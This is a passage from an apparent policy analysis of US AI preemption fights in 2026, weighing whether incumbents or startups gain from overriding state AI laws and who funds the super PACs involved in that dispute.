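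The refunds are also hard to explain if the state super PACs are insurance against Congress failing to pass preemption. In July and August 2026, Congress had passed no preemption statute and the FRONTIER Act offered only a narrow version, so Meta would still have had reason to keep that insurance. But most states had held their primaries by August, and Meta may have given the committees more than they could use.

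Insurance is probably part of the explanation, but a simpler one fits more of the evidence: Meta opposes strict rules wherever they are most likely to pass, which since 2025 has mostly been in the states. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, has described this pattern among companies more generally, telling Obsolete that the businesses that ask states to leave an issue to Congress are often the ones "making it impossible for Congress" to act. His example was net neutrality, where telecom and cable companies had killed a federal effort, so it shows the pattern only in a neighboring industry.

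Lucas Hansen, who founded the AI nonprofit CivAI, gave CIO Dive another explanation. He found it "a bit surprising" that companies were fighting state proposals so hard, because the proposals were not very strict, and suggested that the companies were preparing for "much bigger asks" later. If so, Meta is mainly trying to protect itself against future state laws, and it would want that protection unless Congress preempted them very broadly and permanently.

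### Meta's position in late 2026

Meta has become less specific about what it wants from Washington. As of August 2026, the AI paragraph on its political engagement page calls for "pro-innovation regulation" and "smart regulation" and mentions neither preemption nor the states. Meta's complaint there about a patchwork concerns laws on teenagers' use of the internet. In September, Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement by technology companies to police themselves, which does not override any state law.

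In October, shortly before an election that Democrats were expected to win, Meta's Republican policy chief, Joel Kaplan, announced that he was leaving (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*). His successor will deal with a Congress in which the leading Democratic proposal, Trahan's outline for floor preemption, would let states keep stricter rules. Under a law like that, the makeup of the California legislature would still matter a great deal to Meta.

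## Does the incumbents' support undercut the "Little Tech" argument?

The incumbents' support only partly undercuts the "Little Tech" argument. It shows that they expect to gain from preemption, but startups could gain too, and by more in proportion to their size. Who gains most depends on which state laws Congress overrides. The frontier laws in California and New York put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so overriding them would do little for small firms. Colorado's law on AI in consequential decisions applies to companies of every size, but the main bills of 2026 would mostly leave it in place.

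### The argument and the inference against it

Three months before the House passed the moratorium, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025) that a patchwork of state laws would hit startups hardest because they lack the staff to deal with it. A large platform may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers, and engineers to spare when a state law requires a change to a product. Some startups have no full-time lawyer and would have to take engineers off product development to comply. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, had also worked at a large platform. He told Lawfare that he spent more than eight years at Meta.

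This argument is about fixed costs, which are roughly the same whatever a company's size. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a recorded conversation with Perault, the investor Guido Appenzeller described a typical AI startup as perhaps seven people, most with computer science doctorates and none with a legal background. For them, writing one impact report is a major task.

The largest companies' support for preemption doesn't show that it mainly benefits them. Critics of preemption infer that it does, because companies lobby for what benefits them. Some Republican opponents of the moratorium, such as Senator Josh Hawley, were uneasy about special treatment for Big Tech, a political consultant told Obsolete. But Perault had already conceded that large platforms find a patchwork of state laws "inconvenient, complicated, and costly", so if his argument is right, we would still expect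 them to support preemption.

### A worked example

In an invented example, ten states each pass an AI law that costs every company $200,000 a year to comply with, or $2 million a year for all ten. That is 40% of revenue for a startup that takes in $5 million a year, and 0.001% for a company that takes in $200 billion. If Congress overrides all ten laws and puts nothing in their place, both companies save $2 million a year. The large company has a reason to lobby for this, but the startup may need it to survive.

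A large company would have higher costs than a startup because it has more products to check, but its costs would have to be 40,000 times the startup's to take the same share of its revenue.

Now suppose the ten laws bind only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Preemption still saves the large company $2 million but saves the startup nothing directly. The large company would support preemption in both cases, so its support is no evidence of which case is real.

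The example also assumes that complying with ten laws costs ten times as much as complying with one, which is probably too high. When Obsolete asked for state AI laws with contradictory requirements, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, cited 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but no contradictions. A company that meets the strictest law may have done much of the work for the others. If complying with the first law costs $200,000 and each of the other nine adds $50,000, the startup pays $650,000, or 13% of its revenue. That is still a heavy burden, and working out which of 57 definitions apply is legal work that a small company can't easily do itself.

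### Whom the frontier laws bind

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier developers by the same test as the FRONTIER Act, 10²⁶ training operations. Most of SB 53's obligations apply only to "large" frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

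New York has since adopted the same revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Perault had described an earlier version of the bill that set thresholds for training costs, at $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total. Appenzeller said some startups spend $100 million on training in their first 12 months, and both men preferred a revenue threshold. New York ended up close to what a16z wanted on this point, without preemption.

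The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) sets out the duties at each level. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, send the state regular summaries of risks from their internal use of models, and help pay for the office that oversees them. A company that only builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer.

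Few small firms train models on this scale. Appenzeller put the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about four quadrillion operations per second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take one chip about 790 years, or 10,000 chips about a month. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

Appenzeller called any such threshold a "time bomb" because chips had become a thousand times faster in ten years. He has a point, since after another gain of that size, a single chip could reach the threshold in under ten months. But replacing the state laws with the FRONTIER Act wouldn't solve the problem, because the Act uses the same threshold.

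Startups that fine-tune other companies' models have a more immediate worry. Both states count the computing used for the original training as well as for later fine-tuning, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. Read literally, this could make a startup a frontier developer if it slightly modified an open-weight model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Regulators may not read it that way, but a startup might have to pay a lawyer to find out whether it is covered. If it is, it would have only the lighter duties as long as its revenue was below $500 million.

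Some well-funded startups could face stricter requirements under the FRONTIER Act than under the state laws. For example, a young company might have trained a frontier model, spent $1 billion on AI over three years and earned $100 million in that time. It would be too small to count as a large frontier developer under the state laws but large enough under the federal bill, which would require it to publish a risk framework and have a yearly outside audit.

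### Colorado's law has no size threshold

Colorado's current law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, is very different. It replaced the AI Act of 2024 and covers technology that materially influences decisions about people in areas such as hiring, housing, lending and insurance. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

A company that sells such a system must tell its customers the system's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, and its known limitations. A business that uses the system must notify people that it is doing so. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider it.

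These duties apply to organizations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's new rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day, exempt a company that has less than about $28 million in revenue, handles data on fewer than 100,000 consumers or households, and doesn't earn most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's 2024 act also seems to have made some allowance for small firms, since a 2025 bill proposed broadening an exemption based on the number of employees (Colorado General Assembly, *SB25-318*).

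Colorado's definitions may also favor large model developers over the startups that build on their models. The law excludes a general chatbot if the company doesn't market it for consequential decisions and has a usage policy that prohibits using it for them. It also excludes an earlier developer when an unaffiliated company changes the system's purpose. A startup that turned a general model into a hiring tool would therefore normally have the developer's duties, while the company that trained the model might have none.

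The duties are fairly light. A prominent public notice satisfies the first notice requirement, and a business has to offer human review only where that is "commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation first. So a small firm's actual yearly cost could be well below the $200,000 in the example.

Nobody in the dispute over Colorado's draft rules seems to have a firm figure for what they would cost businesses. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no quantitative analysis of those costs. The complaint is fair, but the lack of data also weakens confident claims that such rules will cripple startups. a16z itself argues in *The Evidence Gap* that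 judges almost never have the data to weigh the costs of a state AI law against its benefits. Perault's post and the conversation with Appenzeller describe the burden on startups vividly, but neither estimates what a startup spends complying with any state AI law.

### Which proposals would help small firms?

The table compares three federal proposals by the state laws that they would override.

| State law | Who must comply | 2025 House moratorium | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
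|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Yes | Yes | Yes, in three areas |
| California's AB 2013, on training data | Developers of every size | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Sellers and users of covered systems, whatever their size | Yes | Mostly no | No |

Preemption limited to frontier models therefore mainly relieves large developers. Microsoft asked for roughly this, and so did Google if its filing is read narrowly. The draft Great American AI Act would also have helped small developers, because its bar on state laws had no size threshold. The moratorium would have reached the most small firms, including those that only use AI to screen tenants or job applicants.

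Perault's proposal for preemption is awkward for a16z's "Little Tech" argument. He wanted Congress to take over regulating how companies design and build models, while states kept enforcing consumer protection and civil rights law. He also said small companies should have to obey laws against harmful uses of AI. Preemption on those terms would remove the frontier laws, which already spare most startups, and would probably leave much of Colorado's law in place.

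The firm's better argument is about laws that states haven't passed yet. Legislators have repeatedly told Perault that they didn't mean to cover small companies and asked him how to leave them out. A state could still get the threshold wrong, and preempting all development laws would remove that risk. But a well-drafted threshold would also protect startups, and the state could still regulate large developers.

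### Indirect costs and growing firms

A law can raise a startup's costs even if it doesn't bind the startup. Many startups pay for access to a large developer's model, and the developer may pass on its compliance costs. In another invented example, a developer with $10 billion in model sales and $20 million in compliance costs could recover those costs by raising prices 0.2%. A startup that spends $1 million a year on the model would pay $2,000 more.

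Losing access to a model would hurt startups much more. Appenzeller said the licenses of some open models now exclude the European Union, which leaves startups there without an important technology. A state law that made developers liable for what others do with their models might have a similar effect. SB 53 is unlikely to, because it doesn't impose this kind of liability, according to Latham & Watkins.

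A successful startup could also grow past the threshold before it has built a legal department. Appenzeller gave the example of a company that reached a yearly revenue rate of $500 million after about 15 months, with only tens of employees. According to a16z, California's law would put it in the same category as Google and Meta. That is true only if the company has also trained a frontier model, and many fast-growing AI companies build on models trained by others. The law also counts revenue over a full calendar year, so a company that had just reached that rate would have some time to prepare. At $500 million in revenue, the $2 million in the worked example would be 0.4% of the total. Perault acknowledged that some policymakers would expect a company with that much money to hire a general counsel.

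### Why incumbents might prefer state rules

If state laws burden startups more than large companies, an incumbent that wanted to hold back its rivals should favor those laws. Google, Microsoft and Meta have instead asked for preemption, which suggests that they care more about their own costs and freedom than about keeping the patchwork of state laws as a barrier to competitors.

This reply works well for laws like Colorado's but badly for the frontier laws. A law that exempts small companies gives an incumbent no advantage over them, so the incumbent has good reason to want it preempted. An incumbent could also hope to hold back its rivals through federal rules, especially if it helps write them, as it could under Google's proposal for an industry-funded regulator.

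### Who wanted the moratorium?

The unnamed lobbyist who told Obsolete that the moratorium was a "fluke" from Andreessen Horowitz compared the large companies to an older brother and the venture capitalists to a younger one. In the lobbyist's account, the companies were making incremental progress when the less experienced firm asked for everything it wanted. If that is right, the broadest version of preemption came from the main advocate of Little Tech, and the incumbents joined in later.

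The claim rests on one anonymous person, whose clients might prefer that a venture capital firm take the blame. The consultant, who advised the moratorium's opponents, told Obsolete instead that tech companies already facing AI bills in several states had begun a coordinated effort to discourage other states. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that lobbied against the moratorium, thought preemption first gained support through a bipartisan House task force in December 2024. He said a16z was "certainly pushing" the idea, along with other tech lobbyists.

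Public documents show that a16z was interested early, but not that it invented the idea. In a February 2025 post, Perault presented a moratorium as an option from the task force's report and said it could prevent lasting harm to competition. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, as quoted by Obsolete, the firm asked for a federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development", which was less than the House later passed.

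Even if the moratorium came from a16z, that wouldn't show it was mainly for small companies. The firm wants startups to compete at the frontier, and by its account some teams of doctoral students have raised more than $100 million to train models. Startups like these have different interests from a seven-person company that sells hiring software.

### Who funds Leading the Future?

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It is separate from Meta's network. Its main super PAC had raised $75.5 million by March 31, 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Together, the four gave more than 99% of the money. Perplexity,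 an AI search company, gave $100,000, or about 0.1%.

Google, Microsoft and Meta are not among the top donors, which counts against the idea that incumbents are behind every push for preemption. But the donors aren't small either. When discussing thresholds, a16z groups OpenAI with Google, Meta and Microsoft as companies vastly larger than a startup. Brockman has also become less committed. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that he had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give another $25 million.

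The filings don't cover all of the network's money. In April the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is nearly twice what the main super PAC had reported, and one affiliated group, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors, as Citation Needed notes. An incumbent could have given money without the public knowing.

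The network's biggest fight was over a frontier law, New York's RAISE Act. Stan reported that it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the act, in a June 2026 Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. By then New York had amended the act to put its heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so defeating Bores would have saved few startups any compliance costs. The network may have wanted to deter other legislators from writing stricter bills. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes deterrence as the model for this kind of super PAC: an industry builds up a very large fund, punishes candidates who oppose its preferred rules, and supports its allies in both parties, as the cryptocurrency industry did in 2024.
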